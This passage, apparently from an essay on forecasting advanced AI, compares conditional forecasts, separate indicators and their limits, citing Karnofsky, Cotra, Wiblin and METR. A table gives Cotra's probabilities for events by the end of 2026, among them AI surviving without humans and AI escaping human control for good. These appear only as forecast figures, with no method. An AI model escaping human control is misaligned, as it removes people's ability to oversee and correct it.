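Forecasters who expect slower change have the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean predictable. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but that did not help anyone in 1890 foresee suburbs or television.

Conditional forecasts, such as those in Karnofsky's 2021 post, separate the arrival of AI from its effects. He gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrived, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least a 33% chance of the second event and 17% of the third. A reader who rejects the last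 step can still accept the earlier ones. But nobody can score the later forecasts unless the earlier events happen.

Separate indicators are the easiest to check. For the end of 2026, Cotra gave median forecasts on Planned Obsolescence for AI companies' revenue, for the length of task AI can complete, and for the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, which she expected to rise from 1% to 2%. She also gave the chance of four much larger events by the same date:

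| Event by the end of 2026 | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|
| AI companies could dismiss their technical staff and lose less than a quarter of their speed | 10% |
| AI outperforms the world's best expert in every field | 5% |
| AI could survive and grow without humans | 2.5% |
| AI escapes human control for good | 0.5% |

A reader could reasonably call any of these the arrival of powerful AI, but the first is twenty times as likely as the last. Listing them separately keeps readers from mistaking a forecast of one for a forecast of another.

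Indicators can still mislead when extrapolated too far. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal the world's current output in early 2028. Indicators can also stop working. By July 2026 the best AI systems had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so the field's most closely watched graph could no longer show how good they were. And a list of indicators covers only the effects somebody thought to include. A forecaster in 1760 might have tracked the price of cloth and the number of steam engines, but probably not the share of people living in democracies.
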